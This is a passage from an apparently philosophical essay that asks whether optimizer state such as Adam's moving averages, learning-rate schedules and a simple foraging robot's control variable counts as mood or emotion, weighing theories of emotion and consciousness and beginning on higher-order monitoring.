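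Kingma and Ba loosely call p/√s a signal-to-noise ratio. When it is low, the right direction is uncertain, so they want smaller steps. Lee and colleagues' formula, described in the first section, also lowers the learning rate when errors look like noise. The foraging robot is cruder, because its m rises after bad surprises whether they come from noise or from a real change.

Adam's adjustments can also last long after their causes have gone. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 1 and a single gradient of 100 arrives, perhaps from a faulty batch of data. This raises s from 1 to about 11. The momentum average returns to normal within about fifty updates, but s takes nearly 700 to lose half of the excess. The weight's steps are about 32% of full size a hundred updates after the shock and still only 46% after a thousand, which in an animal might look like caution after a fright.

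So step 2 of the objection is true. The constants α, 0.9 and 0.999 stay fixed, but the two averages are controlling variables that adjust the effective step size for each weight based on recent history.

### Can Adam's structure rule it out?

One objection to counting Adam as having moods is that moods are general, whereas each of Adam's step sizes belongs to a single weight. A sudden large gradient on one weight doesn't shrink the steps Adam takes on any other.

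This excludes Adam but not other ordinary training methods. Many training programs use one learning rate for the whole network and cut it when the loss stops falling, for example to a tenth of its value after ten passes through the data without improvement. Engineers call this a schedule, but the cut depends on results rather than a timetable, so the learning rate is context-adapted. The rate also applies to every weight, whatever the examples were about. Unlike a mood, the cut is usually permanent, but a program could easily restore the old rate once the loss began to fall again.

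In one respect, such rules are closer to low mood than the robot is. Turner thinks low mood is for saving resources in unpromising circumstances. A related rule, early stopping, saves computing time by ending training when progress stops, while the robot's m leads to more exploration.

Another possible difference is valence, which reflects whether things are going well or badly. Adam's squared-gradient average has none, because squaring removes the sign. The momentum average does have a sign, but it indicates only whether to raise or lower the weight. An engineer could store the negative of a weight and reverse its sign wherever the network uses it. The network would behave and learn exactly as before, but the momentum for that weight would have the opposite sign. Whether things are going well or badly can't depend on how a weight is stored, so the sign of the momentum isn't valence.

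The rule for cutting the learning rate is harder to exclude in this way, because it responds to a lack of progress, which is bad for the training run. Its effects are neither positive nor negative, since smaller steps slow every kind of change. But the effects of m are neutral too, and m is negative only because of what raises it.

Some training methods use a quantity whose sign is more meaningful. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) weights each of a reinforcement-learning agent's updates by the action's "delight", which is its advantage, as in Bennett and colleagues' model, multiplied by how surprising the action was. An S-shaped function turns delight into a weight between 0 and 1. If the agent had only a 10% chance of taking an action, the update gets a weight of about 0.76 when the advantage is 0.5, and about 0.24 when it is −0.5. A rare success therefore changes the agent about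 three times as much as an equally rare failure. Delight is a positive or negative state with a matching effect on learning, but it isn't a mood either, because it belongs to a single action and doesn't carry over to the next.

### Training and behaviour

Moods affect what people do, but Adam works during training. Engineers usually freeze a network's weights after training, so Adam's averages are no longer used. Language models generally don't keep learning while people use them. Hoel (2025) suggests in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that, if human consciousness is linked to continual learning, this limitation is closely tied to the models' lack of consciousness.

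*Mood Manifolds*, by Fumarola and Ruan, illustrates the difference between a setting that affects training and one that affects behaviour. They gave game-playing agents a "mood" made of three numbers: how much reward counts, how much danger counts, and the temperature. One agent read these numbers whenever it chose an action. In a comparison agent, the numbers affected only training. When the researchers froze the weights and then changed the numbers, the first agent's behaviour changed, but there was almost no effect on the second's.

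They also let a controller change the first agent's mood during a maze game with ghosts. When an alarm indicated danger, the controller moved the agent from a reward-seeking mood to a cautious one over ten steps. This cut the chance of a collision after the alarm from 6.1% to 1.7%, without changing any weights. Fumarola and Ruan had trained the agents with Adam, but its averages had no role in the switch. They describe their system as a way to control agents, not a literal model of neuromodulators, so "mood" is a convenient name. Still, their experiment gives a clear reason to deny that training a network with Adam gives it moods once its weights are frozen.

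The reason doesn't apply to agents that learn while they act. Chelu and Precup (2024) note in *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* that recent deep reinforcement-learning systems use Adam or something similar. Such an agent acts, updates its weights from the results, and acts again. If one batch produces an unusually large gradient, the agent will be slower to change some of its habits for hundreds of updates, which affects what it does in the meantime.

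A definition that required moods to affect choices directly, as the robot's m does by raising the temperature, would exclude Adam in every agent. It would also exclude the state that Bennett and colleagues propose as a model of human mood, because that state affects only how far behaviour shifts after each outcome.

| Controlling variable | What it applies to | How it fades | Connection with good or bad | Effect on behaviour |
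|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's squared-gradient average | one weight | by half in about 690 updates | none | only through learning |
| Adam's momentum average | one weight | by half in about 7 updates | none; its sign is a direction | only through learning |
| Rule that cuts a shared learning rate | every weight | usually never | responds to lack of progress | only through learning |
| Foraging robot's m | every site | by half in about 7 ordinary outcomes | responds to bad surprises | learning and choices |

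### Too narrow for a mood, narrow enough for an emotion

Excluding Adam from moods because its step sizes are too specific creates a problem. By Shargel's criterion, a state with a particular object should affect how someone deals with that object and not with others. Adam's averages have this kind of effect, since you need to know the averages for a weight to predict how far it will move.

In a large network, a single weight usually helps with many different tasks, so it's fair to object that a state affecting only one weight affects part of the system and isn't about anything in the world. But in a very simple learner, a weight can correspond to one thing in the world. The foraging robot stores one value estimate for each site, and an engineer could treat each estimate as a weight and let Adam adjust it when the robot visits that site. With α at 0.1, the estimate for a site that kept falling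 short by about the same amount would drop by about 0.1 at each visit. If good and bad surprises of equal size alternated, the estimate would move by only about 0.005 at each visit. Adam would then be doing much the same job as the separate controlling variable for each site discussed earlier.

That design did not seem to be an emotion, because it lacked a formal object such as danger. Adam is excluded here for the same reason. How general a setting is can't show that it isn't affective, because general settings resemble moods and specific ones resemble emotions, at least in that respect. People who want to exclude optimizers from both categories need another test.

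### One number or one for every weight

The theory that mood is a form of momentum makes the comparison with Adam even closer. Bennett and colleagues derived their account of mood by replacing the separate momentum value for each weight with a single running total. Bennett and Davidson (2019) had earlier built two learning agents, one with momentum and one with mood, and tested them on a standard problem with ten slot machines. Both did better than an agent with neither.

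If the single total is a mood because it approximates momentum, it seems odd to deny that momentum itself is a mood. Adam's version does the same job more accurately.

But the approximation changes which behaviour gets the credit. Suppose an agent has five successes in a row at one activity, each with an advantage of 1, then switches to an unrelated activity, where the first outcome is average. If momentum decays by a tenth at each step, about 3.7 units remain from the successes. With separate values for each weight, these units keep strengthening the old activity, even though the agent has stopped doing it, whereas with a single total they strengthen the new activity, even though its only outcome so far was average. People's moods also seem to cause this second mistake.

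One could argue that a mood is general because it is a summary that takes little memory to store. Adam keeps more detailed records, so it has less that resembles a mood. On this view, adding memory could make a system less moody, which is surprising but not absurd.

Chelu and Precup's method is an intermediate case. It applies momentum directly to an agent's probabilities of choosing each action in each situation, not to the weights that produce them. The method carries forward recent changes in the estimated value of each action. They later described this sort of momentum as "mood-like", but a change in the value of one action in one situation is still quite specific, so it lacks the spillover that made the single total look like a mood.

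### What a mood would have to be

Step 4 of the objection, that standard optimizers don't have moods, looks obvious, but how much it proves depends on what a mood is. If moods have to be felt, step 4 is very plausible, although the objection then shows only that adjusting a step size is not enough for feeling, which hardly anyone would dispute. If a mood is any state that does a certain job, step 4 can't be defended by saying that optimizers feel nothing. Shevlin observes that many people would be willing to say that a simple robot has attention, learning or memory, but far fewer would call it conscious, partly because consciousness seems to bring moral status with it. The word "mood" falls somewhere between those terms and "conscious".

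A human example avoids relying on intuitions about machines. When someone walks from bright sunlight into a cinema, their eyes take many minutes to adapt fully. The change depends on recent history, lasts for some time and affects everything the person sees, but nobody would call it a mood. It isn't strictly a hyperparameter, because it governs vision rather than learning or choice. However, it is hard to see why the same kind of adjustment should become a mood just because it applied to learning.

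The natural response is to reject the supposition and look for a further requirement for having moods. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block shows why this can be difficult. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Block imagines a tiny theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. One could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected as the theory specifies, but the machine would not be in pain. Block calls theories "liberal" if they ascribe mental states to things that lack them.

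A theory that identifies mood with a state that rises after bad results and changes how the system learns has the same weakness. It describes so small a part of what moods do that a few lines of code can satisfy it. A functionalist can reply that the description only needs to be expanded to include the effects of moods on memory, attention and emotion.

A fuller theory risks the opposite error, denying mental states to things that have them, which Block calls chauvinism. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, read our novels and enjoy our films, but whose minds process information very differently. It would be prejudiced to deny that they enjoy the films. A theory that required serotonin or a human pattern of gloomy memories might exclude Adam only by excluding every creature unlike us. Block considers a "universal psychology" that would cover very different kinds of minds, but thinks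 we can't yet know whether one is possible.

Block also argues that something could play the whole causal role of a human mind without feeling anything. In his best-known example, a billion people with radios exchange signals to control an artificial body exactly as a brain would. This is an objection to functionalism about feelings, but it gives no reason to deny that the system has states that do what moods do.

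### Small networks

Adding requirements one at a time may not help much. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, make this point about theories of consciousness. If a theory says that feedback between neurons is sufficient, then two neurons connected to each other are conscious. If it requires a loop between perception and action, a thermostat qualifies. They then consider what a theorist might add:

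- **Size:** ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no better a candidate than three.
- **Complexity:** a network of nine neurons can satisfy one published measure.
- **Attention:** a modeller can add it with one extra input from a second small group of neurons.

Herzog and colleagues conclude that such features may be necessary for consciousness but are not sufficient.

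A similar problem arises for moods. An engineer could give Adam a single network-wide setting that shifts after bad results, slowly returns to normal and directly affects choices. The resulting program would pass all the structural tests above and still be very simple. It would be much like the foraging robot.

Michel and Lau reply in *Higher-order theories do just fine* that some theories require more than a tiny network can provide. On the theory they defend, a brain mechanism must tell externally caused perceptions apart from those the brain generates itself, separate meaningful signals from noise, and pass its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. Adam does something loosely like separating signal from noise, which suggests that this requirement is not very demanding on its own. The connection to general reasoning is much harder to reproduce in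 a few lines of code.

A defender of moods in machines could similarly require that the change in settings affect a system that already evaluates events, directs its attention and has emotions or something like them. Adam alone would not meet this requirement. But then the rest of the system, rather than the change in settings, would explain most of why the machine counts as having moods. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) makes the same objection to theories of consciousness, arguing that an ingredient added to save a theory may explain more than the theory's original mechanism. *Silver bullets and sensory horizons* (Herzog and Doerig) holds that a machine could still carry out functions such as distinguishing real from imagined perceptions without being conscious. This objection matters less if a mood only has to play a certain role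 and doesn't have to be felt.

Shevlin suggests avoiding trivial cases by first asking whether the whole system has broad abilities, such as general intelligence, but admits that this doesn't tell us which of its states are conscious. It wouldn't tell us which are moods either, since a person has broad abilities but their eyes' adaptation to the dark isn't a mood.

### Accepting very simple moods

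One could also deny step 4 and accept that optimizers have moods. Theorists of consciousness have made comparable moves. The mathematician Scott Aaronson showed that a large but simple arrangement of logic gates could score arbitrarily high on the measure of consciousness in Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to Shevlin, Tononi accepted that such a system would be conscious.

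If a mood is defined by its role, saying that Adam has moods is less extreme than it sounds, because it doesn't imply that optimizers feel anything or deserve moral concern. The main drawback is that the word "mood" would convey very little. Someone told that a program was in a mood would learn only that its recent history had changed one of its settings.

If settings as specific as Adam's step sizes counted as moods, a network with a billion weights would also have a billion moods during training, or two billion if momentum counted separately. Doerig and colleagues raise a similar problem for consciousness, since if a few neurons were enough for a conscious network, a human brain would contain billions of them. People can be in mixed moods, but not in a billion at once. Counting only settings that apply to the whole system would avoid this problem. The simplest mood in common use would then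 be the rule that cuts a shared learning rate.

A compromise is to treat mood as a matter of degree, since generality, duration and influence on behaviour all vary. Adam's averages could then count as barely mood-like, the shared learning rate as somewhat more so, and human irritability as fully so. This fits the evidence better than a sharp line does, and it explains why the comparison with moods seems only partly right.

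It is hard to decide how much each feature should count. If duration matters most, Adam's squared-gradient average is more mood-like than the robot's m, but if generality matters most, the order reverses. Doerig and colleagues point out that there are no clear cases of consciousness in small networks that could be used to check where a theory draws its line. There are no clear cases of moods in small programs either. Degrees of resemblance also don't settle what something is, since a tree stump can be a little like a chair without being partly a chair.

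The robot's m is similar to the rule that cuts a shared learning rate. The main differences are that m fades by itself and directly affects choices. Anyone who calls m a mood has to either explain why those two features matter so much or also call a routine part of training software a mood.

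## What could separate emotional modulation from ordinary adaptive control?

The force from moving an aircraft's control surfaces by a given amount grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so at twice the speed a quarter of the movement produces the same force. Many autopilots therefore lower their gains, the factors that turn an error in heading or pitch into a movement of the controls, as the aircraft speeds up. This adjustment, called gain scheduling, adapts the autopilot to its circumstances and affects its response to every gust and turn, but nobody thinks it is an emotion.

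Like gain scheduling, the foraging robot's controlling variable, m, adjusts settings to circumstances. Anyone who counts only m as affective needs a positive criterion that separates the two, and theories of emotion offer several.

### Interruption and precedence

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) starts from the fact that people can attend to only a few things at a time. Some needs can't wait in a queue behind other goals, such as those created by a sudden danger, severe thirst or an alarming memory. The mind therefore has to keep checking for urgent needs as it works, and be able to drop its current goal when it finds one. Simon identified emotion with this interruption mechanism, though the theory probably leaves out some of what people call emotion, such as being deeply moved by music.

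The theory explains why emotion fades with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with practice can ride and talk at the same time. The robot's m also falls as its predictions improve, but m never interrupts anything, and a robot on its way to a site finishes the trip whatever m is. Interruption alone can't be enough for emotion, since a computer interrupts its current task whenever someone presses a key.

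The psychologist Nico Frijda's idea of control precedence describes what happens once an emotion has taken over. According to *Impulsive action* (Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld, 2014), an emotional impulse persists until it reaches its goal, resumes after interruptions and takes priority over other actions. An angry person, for example, may keep reproaching someone who has apologised. A high m has nearly the opposite effect, because it makes the robot less likely to stick with the site it rates best.

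### Modes and modulators

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, built on Simon's theory but thought that emotions also keep the mind in a certain mode after the interruption. Suppose someone is watching television alone at home and hears a door open. The fright interrupts them, then keeps them wary and ready to escape for a while. On this theory, a special kind of signal produces that mode. Most signals in the mind have an internal structure and represent something, but emotion signals represent nothing. They spread through the system like hormones and put all of it into the same mode.

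Oatley and Johnson-Laird propose five basic modes: happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger and disgust. Each begins at a turning point in someone's plans. When something frustrates a plan, anger makes the person try harder or become aggressive. When a major plan fails, sadness makes them do nothing or look for a new plan.

The robot's m resembles an emotion signal because it is a bare number that has the same effects throughout the system. But Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe system-wide modes that aren't emotional, such as careful planning and daydreaming, so being system-wide isn't enough to make a mode emotional. An emotion mode prioritizes a small set of goals and actions, which m doesn't do. m also rises only after surprises, and Oatley and Johnson-Laird think surprise is probably not a basic emotion, since it can mark the start of any of the five basic emotions. Even an emotion mode is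 only part of a full emotion, which in adults typically includes a conscious judgement about what has happened.

They contrast mammals with insects and car-assembly robots. In unsuitable surroundings, an assembly robot fails, while a mammal enters an emotional state and may find something else to try. The foraging robot falls somewhere in between, since it starts to explore when its old estimates prove unreliable.

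The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner came closest to treating emotions as hyperparameter settings. In his theory, an emotion is a combination of a few settings, called modulators, that shape everything an agent does, rather than a separate signal. One modulator is activation, or readiness to act quickly. Another is resolution, the level of detail in which the agent perceives and plans. A third is the selection threshold, which keeps the agent from switching back and forth between goals. If its current goal has an urgency of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2, a rival goal takes over only when its urgency passes 0.7. In anger, activation and the threshold are high and resolution is low, so the agent acts fast, sticks to its goal and overlooks details.

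Joscha Bach, who developed Dörner's theory into a computer architecture, adds valence to the combination, and also an object for emotions directed at something. So even in the theory most favourable to m, a change of settings is only one part of an emotion like anger at someone.

### Properties that flies and people might share

Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, wanted criteria that would apply to animals very unlike people, and even to hypothetical Martians. They define an emotion as a central nervous system state that is triggered by particular stimuli and causes behaviour, bodily changes and changes in thinking. They describe four properties that such states tend to have.

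Emotions are scalable. They come in degrees, and a stronger state may lead to different behaviour. For example, an octopus camouflages itself when a threat is far away and jets away when the threat is close. Emotions also have valence, which often shows in opposite behaviours such as approach and withdrawal. They persist after the stimulus has gone, as when fruit flies stay more active for a while after repeated puffs of air. They also generalize. Many different things can cause the same emotion, and that emotion has many effects and carries over into unrelated situations. After researchers shook honeybees vigorously, the bees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell.

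These criteria are fairly easy to meet. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, a 2026 study, reports signs of all four properties in how flies moved around an open arena after isolation, sexual deprivation or shaking. *Animal emotion*, a review of definitions, calls Anderson and Adolphs's definition very broad.

In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026), Adolphs ranks the properties. Valence and priority over other behaviour, which Adolphs credits to Simon, are fundamental, but reflexes already have both. Generalization and scalability begin to set emotions apart. A knee jerk has only one kind of stimulus and one possible response, whereas a tiger, a bear or a person with a gun can all cause fear, and a frightened person may hide, run or fight.

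Adolphs also excludes moods, because they don't come in short episodes, and hunger and thirst, because they aren't about anything in the surroundings. On this usage m isn't an emotion. But it could still belong to the wider category of affect, which in Sloman's *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004) includes moods, desires and preferences as well as emotions.

### A controller built to be emotion-like

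Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, sets a stricter standard, partly to exclude programs in which someone has merely named a variable "fear". On this proposal, emotion-like control needs eight components. The main example is an agent that moves through a crowd and has needs for both company and independence. On each cycle, it goes through these steps:

1. It sorts what it observes into a category, such as "moderately crowded".
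2. It compares its needs with their target levels. The gaps produce drives, valence and arousal, which favour broad policies such as seeking or avoiding others.
3. It looks up similar situations in its memory, which returns their emotional character and how well each policy worked, but not the episodes themselves.
4. It combines the results of steps 2 and 3 into one affective state and one set of policy preferences.
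5. It uses these preferences to score specific actions, such as moving left.
6. It acts and observes the result.
7. It assesses its needs again and rates its success from −1 to 1.
8. It stores the episode for later use.

Suppose loneliness gives seeking company a score of 0.8. In similar crowds in the past, the agent favoured seeking just as strongly, but with a success rating of −0.5, so memory contributes 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4. If the two sources count equally, seeking gets their average, 0.2. Suppose avoiding gets 0. (The full design also adds preferences based on the combined affective state.) Arousal sets the temperature of a softmax rule. At a temperature of 0.5, seeking gets 60% of the weight in choosing an action, and at 0.1 it gets 88%. High arousal lowers the temperature, which makes this agent more decisive, whereas a high m makes the foraging robot less decisive.

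Borotschnig also wanted the design to leave out features that major theories associate with consciousness. The agent therefore has no shared workspace that makes any kind of information available to all its parts, no representations of its own states and no life story linking its episodes. Learning also must not adjust separate modules jointly. In the basic version, all parameters are frozen and the agent learns only by storing episodes, so it has no learning rate for affect to change. Borotschnig's worked toy example shows that such a controller is possible, but not that it outperforms a simpler one.

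One optional addition is a "mood", a running average of the agent's affective state that keeps between 90% and 99% of its old value at each step. At 90%, the update rule is the same as for m, but the robot's m averages bad surprises, while Borotschnig's mood averages a state that already reflects the agent's needs and its experience of similar situations. The foraging robot has no needs, emotional memories or broad policies, so it isn't emotion-like by Borotschnig's standard.

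### Five cases

The table applies these criteria to five examples. The thermostat turns a boiler on at 19°C and off at 21°C. The learning-rate rule, discussed earlier, cuts a network's shared rate when training stops making progress. The person has come home irritable but isn't yet angry about anything.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Autopilot's scheduled gains | Shared learning-rate rule | Foraging robot's m | Irritable person |
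|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupts current goals (Simon) | no | no | no | no | indirectly |
| Puts the whole system into a mode (Oatley and Johnson-Laird) | no | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| Control precedence (Frijda and colleagues) | partly | no | no | no | indirectly |
| Several modulators change together (Dörner and Bach) | no | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Scalability (Anderson and Adolphs) | no | yes | in steps | yes | yes |
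| Valence (Anderson and Adolphs) | disputed | no | in its cause only | in its cause only | yes |
| Persistence (Anderson and Adolphs) | briefly | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalization (Anderson and Adolphs) | no | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| All eight components (Borotschnig) | no | no | no | no | roughly |

The thermostat partly meets the criterion of control precedence. It shows a sort of persistence by heating past 19°C until the room reaches 21°C, and it resumes heating after a power cut. But heating never takes precedence over anything else, because it is the thermostat's only task.

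The person meets two criteria only indirectly. Irritability doesn't itself interrupt anything, but it makes a small annoyance more likely to cause anger, which then interrupts and persists. These two criteria suit emotions better than moods, so failing them doesn't count against calling m a mood.

The autopilot, the learning-rate rule and the robot's m each affect a whole system, but none changes what the system is trying to do, whereas an emotion mode would. The autopilot adjusts several gains together, but these control steering rather than anything like attention or planning. Changing m alters how the robot learns and chooses, but not how much detail it perceives.

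All three also generalize to some extent. The autopilot's gains affect its response to every kind of disturbance but depend only on airspeed. The learning-rate rule responds to a lack of progress whatever its cause, but has only one effect. The robot's m has two effects and applies at every site, but only disappointing amounts of food can raise it.

The robot's m differs from the autopilot's gains mainly in persistence and valence. Persistence is a weak basis for a distinction, because an engineer could add it to the autopilot by setting the gains from the average airspeed over the past minute. The remaining candidates are valence and the breadth of causes and effects that distinguishes the person from all four machines.

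### Good or bad for whom?

In the weakest sense, a state has negative valence if it departs from a target. A room at 17°C is then bad for a thermostat with a higher setting, which acts to correct it. But the target is the householder's. If someone changes the setting to 5°C, the thermostat will let the room get cold without being any better or worse off.

Frijda and colleagues require more, because in their view an event causes emotion only if it affects something the individual cares about. *Artificial Emotion*, a survey of the field by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), describes robots that became more cautious as their power ran down, although nobody had programmed them to show anxiety. The robots needed power to finish their tasks, but that doesn't show that they cared about running out, since a car needs fuel to finish a journey and running out isn't bad for the car.

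A stricter view is that things can be good or bad only for a system that keeps itself alive, as organisms do. This would exclude all four machines in the table. But much of what people care about has little to do with survival. Frijda and colleagues mention knowing the truth and the well-being of others. Defenders of the strict view could reply that only a living thing could come to care about the truth. People may have come to care about it through being alive, but that doesn't show that there is no other way to come to care about it.

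The behavioural approach avoids this dispute. Anderson and Adolphs take from Darwin the principle that opposite emotions produce opposite behaviours. The principle is an imperfect guide to valence, because fear and disgust are both unpleasant, yet fear widens the eyes and nostrils while disgust narrows them. But m fails even this undemanding test, because a variable that rose after good surprises could have exactly the same effects on learning and choice, as an earlier section showed.

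The version of the robot that learns quickly only from bad outcomes has a better claim to valence, because a variable that sped up learning only from good outcomes would have the opposite effect. An engineer could switch from one to the other with one line of code, so if valence is a matter of behaviour, it is easy to build. If valence requires something to matter to the robot, no change to m could provide it, because whether anything matters to the robot depends on the rest of the robot.

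### What coordination costs

Emotions change perception, learning and action together, but ordinary control settings can also coordinate several changes. Many phones have a power-saving mode, in which one variable dims the screen, slows the processor and makes the phone fetch email less often until the battery has recovered. Adolphs, or Oatley and Johnson-Laird, could reply that this is more like hunger than emotion, because it concerns the phone's internal state. But the mode could instead come on for an hour after someone drops the phone twice, and could also lock the camera lens and save files more often. A programmer could write this in an afternoon, and few people would call it fear, even though it would respond to an outside event and protect the phone.

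Recognising what calls for a change in settings is harder than making the change. According to Adolphs, one area of a mouse's midbrain combines the sight of a looming shadow with the sound of other mice's alarm calls into a general signal of threat. Another area uses this signal to select freezing or running, depending on how close the mouse is to shelter. The phone detects only drops, so it wouldn't respond to other threats, such as being carried towards a bath.

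The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck*, an essay by a neuroscientist, treats this kind of inference as the key to studying emotion across species. Its example is a teenager who feels anxious when passing a bully's house, though nothing bad has happened there, and feels calmer near the bully when a teacher is present. Similarly, if rats and mice learn that two neutral stimuli go together and one later becomes associated with something unpleasant, they come to fear the other. The foraging robot can't make such inferences because it learns only how much food each site provides.

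This ability isn't proof of emotion either, since a program can store the fact that two stimuli go together and draw the same conclusion. Borotschnig's eight components are also easy to build in their simplest form, by sorting situations into a few bins, looking up the nearest match and taking weighted sums. Evaluating events well in a wide range of circumstances is harder. If that evaluation is what makes a change of settings emotional, emotion differs from ordinary control mostly in what leads to the change, not in the change itself.

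### Is the boundary a matter of degree?

Adolphs expects biologists to find many states between reflexes and emotions. Birds' courtship displays may be one example. They take priority over other behaviour, have positive valence, last for some time and involve complex sequences of movements. But they tend to be all-or-nothing, and only specific stimuli trigger them. Adolphs thinks where to draw the line may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery".

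Scheutz (2002), in *Agents with or without Emotions?*, explains why a sharp line is hard to find. Emotion is a cluster concept, meaning that emotions have typical features but no set of conditions fits all emotions and nothing else. Scheutz adds that a cluster concept doesn't have to come in degrees. Baldness comes in degrees because a person can have more or less hair, but the features of emotion have no common scale.

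Simply counting features gives odd results. If each "yes" in the table scores one point and each qualified answer half a point, the thermostat scores 1.5, the autopilot 2.5, the learning-rate rule 3, the robot 4 and the person 7.5. This puts the robot closer to the autopilot than to the person, which seems right. But an autopilot that set its gains from its average airspeed over the past minute would score an extra point for persistence and fly worse, because its gains would be out of date whenever the aircraft changed speed. Persistence is useful only when the past is a good guide to what comes next, which a simple count doesn't reflect.

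The boundary between emotional modulation and ordinary adaptive control is probably gradual, but no single scale runs from thermostats to people. *Animal emotion* points out that researchers who study animals define emotion by the key features they choose, and that different choices give different answers about which animals have emotions. Which machines have emotions also depends on the features chosen.

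### Does the word "emotional" add anything?

Sloman complains that people apply "emotion" so loosely that their claims about it lose their content. For example, some researchers claim that intelligence requires emotions. This is trivially true if every goal and preference counts as an emotion, but false if emotions are states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, because such states often interfere with sensible decisions.

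In 1981, Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that an intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that inevitably made emotional states possible. Those states would be a by-product of the mechanisms, so the robot wouldn't necessarily need emotions, though some readers took the argument to mean that it would. Likewise, the tuning of learning may not require emotions, even if the two share some brain chemistry, as Doya's proposal suggests.

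Scheutz lists what researchers should explain when they say that a robot has an emotion: what kind of state it is, why it deserves the name, how it differs from other states with that name, how they implemented it and why the implementation counts as that emotion. For m, only the questions about what kind of state it is and how it is implemented are easy to answer. Its update rule and the formulas for the learning rate and temperature describe everything it does. Someone who already knows these can't predict anything new from being told that the robot is "anxious".

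One objection is that the same argument would make the word "irritable" redundant for a person whose brain had been completely described. The word is useful because nobody has such a description, and because it helps us predict that the person will snap at a colleague or complain about dinner. Similarly, calling an octopus "afraid" lets someone who knows nothing about its neurons predict that it will hide, flee or release ink.

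This reply works for people and octopuses but not for the foraging robot. The full description of m is only a few lines long, so there is little need for a shorter one. Calling the robot "anxious" would also lead to false predictions. An anxious animal watches for danger and tends to expect the worst, whereas a robot with a high m chooses more randomly and learns as much from an unexpected meal as from a disappointment. "Afraid" would work better for an agent like Borotschnig's, since someone who heard the word could correctly guess that the agent would avoid situations similar to those that had gone badly.

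Another objection is practical: emotion modules make a system more complicated without improving its work. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people found a robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion, but the robot took much longer to complete an assembly task. However, that study was about displays of emotion, so it is weak evidence about whether internal changes like m are useful.

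According to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, some researchers avoid some of these problems by writing "fear-like" or "anxiety-like", which leaves open whether the animal feels anything. Others, such as the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, prefer not to use "emotion" for animals and write about "survival circuits" instead. Calling m "anxiety-like" would be no improvement, though, because an animal described that way still has to behave as if it were anxious, and the robot doesn't.

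## What would a higher-order representation of such a state be about?

The foraging robot's controlling variable, m, sets its learning rate and temperature, but no other part of the program keeps track of m, so the robot can't detect what state it is in. People in a bad mood usually know it, and some theorists think this kind of awareness is what makes a mental state felt. An engineer could add a monitor, an extra variable that represents the robot's state, but would first have to decide which aspect of that state it should represent.

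### Higher-order theories

Someone who drives home while thinking about dinner must see the traffic lights, since they stop at the red ones, but may not be aware of seeing them. Higher-order theories of consciousness are attempts to explain what is missing in cases like this. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Consciousness Paradox* explains, these theories generally include the transitivity principle, that a conscious state is one the person is in some way aware of being in. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* credits David Armstrong, David Rosenthal and Peter Carruthers with developing versions of the idea independently between 1968 and 1996.

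On most versions of higher-order theory, being aware of a state means representing it. A driver's perception of a red light is a first-order representation because it is about the light, while the thought "I am seeing red" is higher-order because it is about the perception. This thought is usually not conscious itself. The driver would need another representation to become aware of it, as when someone deliberately examines their own experience. First-order theorists such as Ned Block think that the right kind of visual processing is enough for an experience, and that attention and thought only allow the person to notice and report it.

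In 1993 the philosopher Alvin Goldman objected to higher-order theories that a rock doesn't become conscious when someone has a belief about it, and asked why a mental state should. The standard reply is that only mental states can become conscious in this way, but it isn't obvious that a learning rate is a mental state.

### LeDoux and Brown on fear

LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, extend this approach to emotions. When someone finds a snake at their feet, circuits centred on the amygdala detect the threat and trigger defensive responses such as freezing and a racing heart. LeDoux and Brown argue that these circuits influence fear but don't produce the feeling. Images that people can't consciously see activate the amygdala without those people reporting fear, and people with a damaged amygdala can still feel afraid. Majeed, in *The New LeDoux*,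 points out that such findings separate threat responses from felt fear whether or not a higher-order theory is true.

On LeDoux and Brown's account, the feeling develops in stages:

1. Visual areas of the brain represent the snake.
2. Networks in the cortex combine this with memories, including facts about snakes, knowledge of what fear involves (a "fear schema") and information about the person. The result is a higher-order representation, but it isn't yet conscious.
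3. A further representation takes up the combined one, and the person consciously feels afraid.

If the combined representation left out the self, the person would be aware that a dangerous snake was present but wouldn't feel fear. LeDoux and Brown summarize this as "no self, no emotion". Including the self isn't enough for emotion, though, since people can be aware that they are looking at a pencil without feeling anything about it. The snake is different because it activates the fear schema and, usually, the threat circuits. Those circuits cause the release of neuromodulators, which affect the networks that produce the feeling.

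In this account, neuromodulators come closest to adjusting hyperparameters. They influence how the brain builds its representation of danger, but that representation doesn't have to be about them, just as a shaky hand affects a drawing without appearing in it. A change of settings could therefore alter what someone feels even if they never represented the change.

### Two robots and four monitors

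Two variants of the foraging robot help to separate the things a monitor might represent.

A run of bad surprises has raised the idle robot's m to 0.65, so its learning rate is 0.36 and its temperature is about 0.74. The robot then returns to its dock for the night. Because m changes only after an outcome, the settings stay the same until morning, but the robot makes no choice that could reveal them.

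The faulty robot has m at 0 and normal settings. Its two sites reliably provide meals worth 1.0 and 0.5. It chooses the better site 88% of the time, but a faulty motor takes it to the site it didn't choose on about 29% of its trips, so it reaches the better one only 66% of the time. A robot with a working motor and m at 0.65 would reach the better site equally often. The faulty robot recognises where it has ended up and finds the meal it expects there, so it has no bad surprises and m stays at 0.

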